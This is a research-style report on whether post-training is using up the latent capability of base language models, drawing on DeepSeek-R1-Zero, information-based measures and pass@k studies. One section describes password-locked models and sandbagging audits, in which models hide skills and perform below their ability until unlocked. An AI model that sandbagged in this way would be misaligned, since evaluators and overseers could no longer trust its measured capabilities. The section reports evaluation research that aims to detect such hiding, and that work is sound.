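# Whether the unused capability of base models is running out

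## What latent capability is and what it would mean for it to run out

Large language models are programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Developers build them in two stages. Pretraining, which is long and expensive, gives the model most of its knowledge, and post-training shapes how the model uses it. After pretraining, a model can often do things with modest further training, better prompting or tools that it does not do by default. These abilities are called latent capability, and bringing them out is called elicitation.

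Elicitation has become a large part of progress in the field. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. Earlier improvements came mostly from bigger models, more data and more computing power in pretraining. If developers are now drawing on capability that pretraining left unused, it matters whether the supply is finite or whether each new model adds more.

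### How developers build and extend a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's weights. In pretraining, a developer has the network predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text from the tokens before it, and adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its DeepSeek-V3 model on web pages and e-books containing a great deal of mathematics and code, and a network cannot predict the next line of a worked proof well without learning some mathematics. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write five more questions, because questions also follow one another in exam papers.

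Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, people collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce them, so the results depend heavily on the quality of the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses instead of copying examples, a scoring rule grades them, and training raises the probability of the ones that score well. For a chatbot, the grade often comes from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses only tasks that a program can grade, for instance by comparing a final number with the answer key or by running code against test cases.

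Two other methods get more from a model without changing its weights. One is to use more inference compute, the computation a model does when it answers, by letting it write out longer reasoning or by sampling many answers and keeping the most common. The other is to build a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory, repeated attempts or other copies of itself to work with. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw.

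### One base model before and after

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the clearest public case of a base model with a lot left in it. DeepSeek took the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and applied RLVR directly, with no supervised fine-tuning first. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, tracked its score on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics contest in which every answer is a number. The score is the share of problems the model gets right at a single attempt, averaged over repeated samples. It stood at 15.6% when the reinforcement learning began and at 77.9% when it ended, 10,400 steps later. Taking the most common of many answers brought it to 86.7%. (The original January version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gave 71.0% where the revised one gives 77.9%, which is why both figures circulate.)

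Each training step used 32 questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each, and a program gave credit for a correct result and for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. The algorithm then took each answer's reward, subtracted the mean reward for the 16 answers to that question, and divided the result by the standard deviation of those rewards. Without the format credit, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25, and each right answer gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This kind of RLVR therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

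The reinforcement learning also took little computation. Pretraining took 2,664,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one specialised chip), according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 101,000, a little under 4% of that. A gain of 62 points from so little computation is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning built the mathematical ability from nothing. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature*, reaches the same conclusion. It credits pretrained models with "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, which hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation can unlock. It also suggests that this potential came from the pretraining text, which contained a good deal of step-by-step reasoning, including web pages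 with answers that OpenAI's models had written. The base model could therefore already generate plausible solutions for the reinforcement learning to select from.

This is only suggestive. Words such as "verify", "mistake" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, which looks like an existing habit getting stronger. But "wait", as a marker of second thoughts, was nearly absent early on and surged only after step 8,000, which looks more like something new. The model may also have memorised test questions, because DeepSeek's filter for overlaps between the training data and the tests could not catch paraphrases. It is somewhat reassuring that DeepSeek-R1, a more polished model that DeepSeek built on the same base, solved 75% of AIME 2025, a contest that appeared after its training.

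The pattern is not limited to DeepSeek. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter by someone who does this work, compares a base model to a Formula 1 chassis that the team keeps improving all season. Its example is OLMoE, a small open model whose makers raised its average test score from 35 to 48 by improving post-training while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. Outsiders rarely get scores from before and after post-training for the strongest closed models. R1-Zero is nearly two years old, but it is still the example to start from because DeepSeek published its scores before and after training, along with the cost.

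### Why the gap has no size of its own

The pool of a base model is the gap between what the model does now and the best it could do under a stated set of methods and within a stated budget. "Now" refers to the best version in ordinary use; on the day pretraining ends, that is the base model itself. For a base model B, a set of methods M and a budget C,

$$\text{pool}(B; M, C) = \max_{m \in M,\ \text{cost}(m) \le C} S(m(B)) - S_{\text{now}}(B)$$

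where S is the score on a chosen test and m(B) is what method m makes of the base model. Without M and C the expression has no value. DeepSeek's own results show how far the number can move. Every row below starts from the same base model and its 15.6%.

| What DeepSeek applied to the base model | AIME 2024 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat-style post-training (DeepSeek-V3) | 39.2% | 23.6 points |
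| Fine-tuning on a few thousand long solutions (an early stage of DeepSeek-R1) | 59.0% | 43.4 points |
| RLVR alone (R1-Zero) | 77.9% | 62.3 points |
| Several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (DeepSeek-R1) | 79.8% | 64.2 points |
| RLVR alone, with a majority vote over many answers | 86.7% | 71.1 points |

The upper rows somewhat overstate what the simpler methods achieve without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took only 5,000 GPU hours, but it included training on outputs from a model of the R1 series, so the 39.2% already reflects some of the gains from reinforcement learning. The long solutions in the second row began as R1-Zero's answers, which DeepSeek then filtered and rewrote.

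How much latent capability a team finds depends on its budget as much as its method. DeepSeek capped R1-Zero's answers at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, then doubled the cap, and both the score and the length of the answers jumped. A team that had stopped at the lower cap would have reported less latent capability for the same base model and algorithm. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers testing for dangerous abilities include budget in the question they ask: "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" However, they count only gains on top of standard post-training, so what they call overhang leaves out most of what R1-Zero illustrates.

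The gains from each method can't be measured separately and added up, because the methods interact. Majority voting over 64 samples took OpenAI's GPT-4o from 9.3% to 13.4% on AIME 2024, which removed under 5% of its errors, but it removed about 40% of R1-Zero's. The two have different base models, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Goemans and colleagues' observation that reinforcement learning made models better able to benefit from inference compute. The training signal also matters. In small controlled experiments, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that rewards for the final result alone could not take a model past the limits of its base, while dense and accurate rewards along the way could.

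Measurements of latent capability also depend on the choice of test. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software repairs, R1-Zero scored 43.2% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 42.0%. The small gap could mean that the base model had little unused capability in this area, or that DeepSeek had hardly looked for it, because evaluations there take so long that the team did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. Any measurement of latent capability is a lower bound, since it covers only the methods somebody has tried, and it applies to only one base model. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly argues that the effect of RLVR can be understood only relative to what the base model can already do.

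The list of methods also needs a limit on how much training it allows. If it allowed enough to repeat pretraining, every capability would count as latent, even in an untrained network. Training that falls short of that is harder to classify. DeepSeek ran its reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, a much smaller base model from Alibaba, and got 47.0% on AIME 2024. When it fine-tuned the same base on about 800,000 samples produced largely with DeepSeek-R1, it got 72.6%. The extra 25.6 points may have come from capability already latent in the small model, or from capability transferred from the large one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) reserves the word elicitation for training that only makes already accessible behaviours more reliable, and telling whether a gain meets that definition takes a formal test.

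### Three claims that share the word depletion

Someone who says that latent capability is running out may mean that one old base model has less of it left. With methods and budget fixed, this is true almost by definition, because each improvement to the version people use closes part of the gap to the best version they could have. But a model can have little unused capability left in contest mathematics and still have plenty in other tasks. The last training stage of DeepSeek-R1 raised its score on the AIME mathematics contest only from 78.1% to 79.8%, and the team attributed this to the amount of reasoning training it had already done. The same stage raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges replies to general requests, from 62.1% to 87.6%.

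A stronger claim is that the newest base model has less unused capability than its predecessors had at the same age. Contributors to an online forum debated in 2025 whether unused capability is growing. The comparison must use the same methods and budget for each model, because otherwise better methods will look like more capability in the base model.

For anyone worried about surprises, the most important claim is that the largest possible sudden jump is getting smaller. The size of that jump is the gap between the best system anyone is using, whichever base model it is built on, and the best that any existing base model could reach. An unlock, which is a new method that markedly raises what existing base models can do without new pretraining, could cause such a jump. The gap has to account for methods that nobody has discovered yet, which makes it much harder to measure. A discontinuity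 is a jump well above the earlier trend, and its size is naturally measured in months or years of progress at the old rate.

An invented example shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. A new base model arrives two years after an old one, the methods and budget stay the same, and the test has no maximum score.

| | Score now | Best reachable | Pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
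| Old base model, at release | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Old base model, two years later | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| New base model, at release | 35 | 95 | 60 |

The old model's pool has fallen from 40 points to 10, so it is nearly depleted. The new model's pool is 60 points, compared with 40 for the old model at release. The largest possible jump has also grown, from 40 points to 45. At the start, it ran from 20 to 60. Two years later, the best system in use is the old model at 50, and a method that brought out everything in the new model would raise the best score to 95. The best score in use had been rising by 15 points a year, so the largest possible jump grew from about 2.7 years of progress to 3.

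If the new model could instead reach only 85, its pool would be 50 points, still larger than its predecessor's, but the largest jump would shrink to 35. New base models can keep having bigger pools while the room for surprise narrows, because heavy post-training of older models has raised the level from which any jump would start. If the new model's developer did most of the post-training before release, so that it came out at 80 instead of 35, little of either gap would remain for outsiders to see.

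On the depletion view, heavier post-training is using up the latent capability from pretraining, so each new method has less to bring out and large jumps become less likely. On the renewal view, bigger base models add latent capability at least as fast as post-training uses it up, so there is still as much room for a large jump, or more.

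## How to tell elicitation from teaching

Post-training can raise a model's score by bringing out latent capability or by teaching the model something it lacked, and only the first uses up the pool of unused capability. In the invented example above, the old base model's pool shrank from 40 points to 10 because we assumed that its whole 30-point gain came from elicitation. If the training instead taught 30 points' worth of new skills, the best reachable score may also have risen, from 60 to 90, which would leave the pool at 40. The model's score is the same in both cases, so a large post-training gain is evidence of depletion only to the extent that it came from elicitation.

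Test scores can't distinguish elicitation from teaching, because a model with a latent skill scores the same before training as a model without it, and may score the same afterwards. Elicitation and teaching differ in how much the training has to supply, and a model that already has the skill should need very little.

### Counting the bits a model has to learn

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turned this idea into a number. Their measure, Excess Description Length or EDL, applies to supervised fine-tuning, where every example has an input and a correct answer. Just before the model trains on an example, it gives the correct answer some probability p, and its loss on that example is −log₂ p bits. That makes 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for a quarter, and nearly nothing for an answer the model was sure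 of. For n examples,

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here θᵢ₋₁ is the model's weights just before it trains on example i, ℓ is the loss on that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on fresh examples.

To see what the formula measures, suppose Alice has the questions and the answers, Bob has only the questions, and both have a copy of the same model. Alice sends the answers one by one, in a code that uses few bits for answers to which the model assigns high probability and many bits for unlikely ones. After each answer, both update their copies in the same way. The sum in the formula is the length of Alice's whole message. The term after the minus sign is the number of bits needed to send the same number of new answers with the final model. The difference measures how much of the message the model absorbed and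 can use again.

Suppose there are 100 examples and the loss drops from 2 bits to 0.2. The drop comes after 5 examples for one model and after 80 for another.

| | Drop after 5 examples | Drop after 80 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bits to send the 100 answers | 5 × 2 + 95 × 0.2 = 29 | 80 × 2 + 20 × 0.2 = 164 |
| Bits for 100 new answers, finished model | 100 × 0.2 = 20 | 100 × 0.2 = 20 |
| EDL | 9 | 144 |

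Both models finish with the same accuracy, but one had to absorb 16 times as much information to get there. EDL per example also changes with the amount of data. After 50 examples, the fast learner's EDL is 9 bits, or 0.18 per example, and by 100 examples it has fallen to 0.09 per example. The slow learner has learned nothing usable after 50 examples, so its EDL is zero, but it then climbs to 1.44 bits per example. Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall in EDL per example as a signature of elicitation and a temporary rise as a signature of teaching.

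They explain this with toy models. "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable answers to "What is 2 + 2?", and a model that can give all of them needs only one example to learn which kind to give. It needs many more examples to learn a task made of many separate facts. If there are 100 facts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 520 examples on average before every fact has come up, and until then the model fails on the ones it hasn't seen.

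If the training answers are random, EDL is near zero, as it should be, because memorising them doesn't help a model with new questions, however much training it takes. But EDL can include gains from learning a format rather than a skill. A model may improve quickly at first only because it learns to begin with "The answer is", so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

The experimental evidence for EDL looks good so far. *Bits That Count* (2026) applied it to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, and found that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. Sometimes a single example was enough to elicit a skill. Donoway and colleagues tested Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and a small model named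 TinyStories-1B. In the most convincing test, teaching a model multiplication first turned a later task from a teaching case into an elicitation case, and cut the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100. This means that post-training can add to the pool of unused capability as well as deplete it, because once a model has learned one skill, others may become easy to elicit.

EDL has no natural cut-off between elicitation and teaching. Its value also depends on the training algorithm, so comparisons between models have to use the same one. A low EDL has to be read alongside the gain in score, because a model that learned nothing has a low EDL, and so does one that learned a rule covering only a few of the test questions. The biggest limitation for this report is that the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't apply to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose 62-point gain came entirely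 from reinforcement learning.

### Training only a handful of parameters

Another approach is to limit how much the model can store during training. If a skill appears when training can change only a few parameters, most of the skill must already have been in the model, because so few parameters can't hold it.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) trained only a small, randomly chosen set of a model's parameters and measured how much of the gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one this closed. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The share closed followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters increased. The pattern held across model families, sizes and types of task, including for reasoning models, and it also held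 when inference compute was increased.

Choosing the parameters at random makes the result stronger, because a more careful choice might need fewer. The counts are therefore upper bounds on the minimum. But "up to half" describes the best cases, and the gap between a raw base model and a fine-tuned one includes minor abilities such as answering in the right format.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, pushed the idea further and used reinforcement learning, which EDL doesn't cover. They replaced each weight matrix W with

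$$W_{\text{new}} = W + U\Sigma\,(v_1 P_1 + \dots + v_u P_u)\,V^{\top}$$

Here U, Σ and V come from W and hold its strongest components, the P matrices are random and fixed, and training changes only the numbers v. Many layers can share the same v, so the total number of trained values can be as low as one. Training 13 such numbers raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much as 26 characters of text, which is too little space to write down even one worked solution, let alone a method for solving word problems.

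This looks like near-proof of elicitation, but some of what it elicited may have been trivial. In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues took their starting scores from another team, and there the same untrained model already had 88.2% on GSM8K. Training 13 parameters brought it to 91.8%. Much of the original 15-point gain may therefore be a matter of how the test posed the questions and read the answers. The harder tests are more informative. These are the average scores on six mathematics tests, including GSM8K and AIME 2024:

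| Parameters trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

Training just 196 parameters achieved 87% of the gain from training all 7.6 billion for the general model, but only 29% for the mathematics model. This could mean that full training taught the mathematics model more, or just that its latent skill was harder to reach through so few parameters. A small update that works is good evidence of elicitation, but one that fails proves little, because the method may be at fault. For example, supervised fine-tuning of 13 parameters got Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to only 83% on GSM8K, while reinforcement learning with the same 13 reached 91%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model copying written solutions has to learn their wording along with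 the useful part, whereas a reward only indicates whether the answer was right.

It is also uncertain what the model already had. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, training the 13 parameters partly brought out familiarity with the test. They also suggest that training may mostly change the model's style, for example by making its answers longer, which is known to help in mathematics. That would still count as elicitation. However, all of these results concern mathematics, and a skill that depends on unfamiliar facts may behave quite differently.

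The argument about rewards puts a rough upper limit on how much information R1-Zero could have received from its training signal. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit. With 32 questions per step, 16 answers to each and 10,400 steps, DeepSeek's correctness checks supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. This is far less than a pretraining corpus contains, but it is about 25,000 times what 13 parameters can hold, so the rewards could still have taught the model a lot. The case for elicitation in R1-Zero therefore still rests mainly on the low cost of the training and on what the base model could already do.

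### What a model can already reach

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Yuhao Li and Shengchao Liu define a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can practically produce within a limited budget. Training is elicitation if it makes behaviours already in the base model's accessible support more frequent, and creation if it brings new behaviours within reach. The definition needs the word "practically" because a language model gives almost every possible text some probability above zero, so in the strict mathematical sense it can already produce almost any text.

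Much reinforcement learning rewards good answers while penalising the model for drifting away from where it started. The best possible outcome of such training has a simple form:

$$q^*(y|x) \propto p_0(y|x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model multiplies the probabilities that the base model already gives to its answers. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the strength of the penalty, β, is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β) = e⁵, or about 148. A model that was right 1% of the time becomes right 60% of the time, which would look like a new skill on a test. But a model that was right once in a million tries becomes right only about once in 6,700, which nobody would notice.

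Real training is less favourable to rare answers than the formula, because it can reward only what the model writes. With 16 attempts per question, as in R1-Zero, an answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt appears in about 1.6% of groups, and an answer with a one-in-a-million chance appears in about one group in 62,500.

The boundary between elicitation and teaching therefore depends on how many samples a team draws. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a team that draws 10 samples has a 1% chance of seeing a correct solution and will probably conclude that the model can't solve the problem. A team that draws 5,000 has a 99% chance of seeing one. If training later makes the solution routine, the first team will think it created a capability, while the second will think it elicited one. Both descriptions are acceptable if each team states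 how many samples it drew, just as with the size of the pool.

Other solutions are out of reach because they need a long series of unlikely steps. If a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, one complete attempt in ten billion succeeds. But if a program checks every step and lets the model retry until it is right, the proof takes about 100 tries at individual steps. Li and Liu put this kind of search closer to creation, since ordinary sampling would not have found the proof. The pool can extend further than accessible support, because the stated methods may well include a scaffold that checks and retries, in which case the proof was already latent.

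The name of the training method also doesn't show whether a capability was elicited or taught. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty may only reweight what the base model does, while supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions may add something new. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B on samples from DeepSeek-R1 may have added something new in this way. One could check by sampling the untrained model many times to see whether comparable solutions ever appear. Because the training was supervised, one could also compute the EDL from DeepSeek's training logs. Li and Liu give no measurements of accessible support, and they present it as a diagnostic idea with no single agreed way to estimate it.

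### Checks with skills that researchers hid on purpose

All of these methods assume that a latent skill is easy to recover. To test that, researchers need a model whose latent skill they know in advance, so they build models that show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. The score with the password measures the model's actual skill, and researchers check how close a method can get to that score without the password.

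Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tried this with models of about 7 billion parameters. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each one carries little information. When the demonstrations were poor, the model stayed below its real ability no matter how many it was trained on. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but did badly in mathematics when the model started out too weak to find correct solutions.

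Later results are mostly consistent with this. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (*The Elicitation Game*, 2025) found that prompting could recover hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could recover it from their most resistant model on a coding task. Le, Tan and Williams-King (*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, 2026) matched fine-tuning without changing any weights, recovering 94% to 101% of the performance gap in eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

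*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, found that one correct demonstration of the test task fully restored the hidden performance, while demonstrations of other tasks did not. The largest model tested was Llama-3.3-70B. Some ordinary models with nothing hidden also improved, which made it harder for the auditors to tell which models were underperforming. That improvement is useful to anyone measuring unused capability, because a single example can hardly have taught those models much.

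So fine-tuning on good examples of the right task rarely misses a skill that somebody planted. Natural latent capability may be harder to find. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their models had been trained on the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to recover. In a toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to recover. These tests also don't measure how often a method mistakes a newly taught skill for a latent one. The experiment that taught multiplication in advance is better evidence on that.

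### How far this reaches to the frontier

None of these works reports an EDL or a minimum parameter count for a leading closed model. Donoway and colleagues describe EDL tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Morris and colleagues name models with 3 to 8 billion. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance. Morris and colleagues expect this to continue up to models with trillions of parameters, which is a long extrapolation from one family and one subject.

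Developers have used fine-tuning to look for hidden abilities in frontier models. In 2024, Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to test it for dangerous capabilities. This kind of test measures how well the model can perform, but not whether the fine-tuning elicited the ability or taught it. Greenblatt and colleagues add that the test may have underestimated what Claude 3 could do because the demonstrations came from a weaker model.

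Access is the main obstacle for outsiders, since both EDL and the few-parameter experiments require control over the training. The developers have that control, and three of the four people who introduced EDL worked at Anthropic. An outsider who can query the base model can use a cruder method, sampling many answers to each problem and computing pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct.

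## How to estimate latent capability by repeated sampling

A base model that solves a problem once in 200 tries already has some ability to solve it, and post-training might make that success routine. Pass@k measures how much of this rare success a model has. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

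The score on a test is the chance that at least one attempt at a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems. If a model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts, it has a 72% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 256 attempts.

Nobody knows p in advance. Researchers therefore draw n answers to each problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

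The fraction is the share of possible groups of k answers drawn from the n that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers among 256, for example, the estimate of pass@128 is 75%. Drawing only 128 answers would give a yes or a no, which is a much noisier estimate. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses this estimator with 256 answers per problem, and measures the effect of training on coverage as the trained model's pass@256 minus the base model's.

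Pass@k also gives one concrete definition of the pool. The method is to draw k answers and have a perfect checker pick out a correct one, and the budget is k answers. The pool is then the base model's pass@k minus the score of the version in ordinary use.

### How training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 0.5% of the time. Training then raises its success rate to 90% on 60 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40.

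| | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pass@1 | 0.5% | 54% |
| pass@16 | 8% | 60% |
| pass@64 | 27% | 60% |
| pass@256 | 72% | 60% |
| pass@1,024 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is over 100 times better at a single attempt, but it solves fewer problems in 256 attempts. The two curves cross at about 183 attempts. Training didn't make any new problem solvable here, since the base model could already solve all 60. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes losses like the other 40 to the training objective, which rewards the average over all problems, so a model can get worse at some while it improves at most.

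Those 40 problems are still part of the base model's latent capability, because the developer still has the original weights and can train them differently. A fall in the trained model's pass@256 therefore does not itself measure how much latent capability has been used up. Measured with 256 attempts and a perfect checker, latent capability has shrunk from about 72 points to 18, because the version in use now scores 54.

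Pass@k is not very informative when k is very large. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems on which the model has any chance of success, and even random typing has some chance. It proposes instead to report the share of problems that a model solves at least some stated fraction of the time. At a threshold of 50%, the base model in the example scores 0 and the trained model scores 60.

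### Crossing curves in real models

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues first reported this crossing for many models and tests in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR in three areas.

| Area | Models before RLVR | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
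| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Only the mathematics experiments started from pretrained models with no instruction tuning. Both models in each comparison received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens in most tests. The largest k was typically 128, 256 or 1,024, depending on the test.

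The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved only one that the base model did not.

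They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, and tested it on 821 competition problems kept out of training.

| GRPO steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 steps, the model had lost less than a point at pass@256, but the loss grew as training went on. Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and three of them ended slightly above the base model at pass@256 on these problems. All six did on MATH500, although the base model already scored 96.2% there, which left little room for improvement. So RLVR may not always narrow what a model can solve. The more robust result is that, with all six algorithms, the trained model's accuracy on a single attempt was still 41 to 45 points below the base model's pass@256.

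Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model's solutions were new by measuring how likely the base model was to write them. The solutions were among the base model's most likely answers, although this check covered only two problems. The trained model did worse at large k partly because its answers were less diverse. When Yue and colleagues made its output as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved but still fell short of the base model's.

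Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, had a pass@k curve well above that of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new reasoning patterns while current RLVR cannot. That fits the distinction between teaching and elicitation, but they tested only one distilled model. The curve would also have risen if the base model could already produce the solutions once in 100,000 tries and distillation made them common.

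More recent experiments show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning made models much better at recalling facts in a few attempts, but their lead shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B's pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop is only one problem in a test of 30, so it is weak evidence on its own.

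### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Models guess better than that, so luck could account for much of a high pass@1,024 on AIME.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was just guessing. They removed AIME problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30, and then read the solutions to the hardest problems that remained. The base model had answered seven of these correctly. Leaving out one unclear case, it had produced at least one sound solution to five of the other six. On the hardest GSM8K problems, it had a sound solution to 24 of 25. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing is nearly useless because the code has to pass a set of tests.

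Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked solutions on a much larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR-trained version of it, and had a smaller model judge each solution several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as usual, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was clearest on AIME 2025, which was published after the base model's training cutoff.

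This is the best reason to distrust the crossing on AIME, but it isn't conclusive. The trained model's advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon produced sound solutions, and it disappeared on Minerva. The judge was also a language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, and it had to assess whether the reasoning was complete as well as accurate, which could count against a base model that skips steps. Even if RLVR makes sound reasoning more common at every k tested, it may be reinforcing reasoning that the base model already produced occasionally.

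### Longer training and harder problems

Another reply is that most RLVR runs stop too early. ProRL, a method from NVIDIA, trains for much longer and tries to keep the model's answers varied. Its developers reported that it expands what a model can solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested this claim question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*, using up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. Four of them had also worked on ProRL, so they had no obvious motive to discredit it.

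Out of 3,404 questions, the later ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model had never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. In mathematics it gained 9 and lost 62. Some of these changes are due to chance. If two identical models each solve a question once per n attempts on average, and each gets n attempts, there is a 23% chance that only the second succeeds. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain more than three losses for every gain.

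The results varied a lot by task. On one graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model was right 96% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, and both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% and the starting model 4% at one attempt, but at 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On a larger graph-colouring task and on BoxNet, a planning puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. Longer training can therefore extend what a model is able to solve, but so far only on particular tasks. The starting model had also been distilled, so these results are weak evidence of how much capability longer training would bring out of a raw base model.

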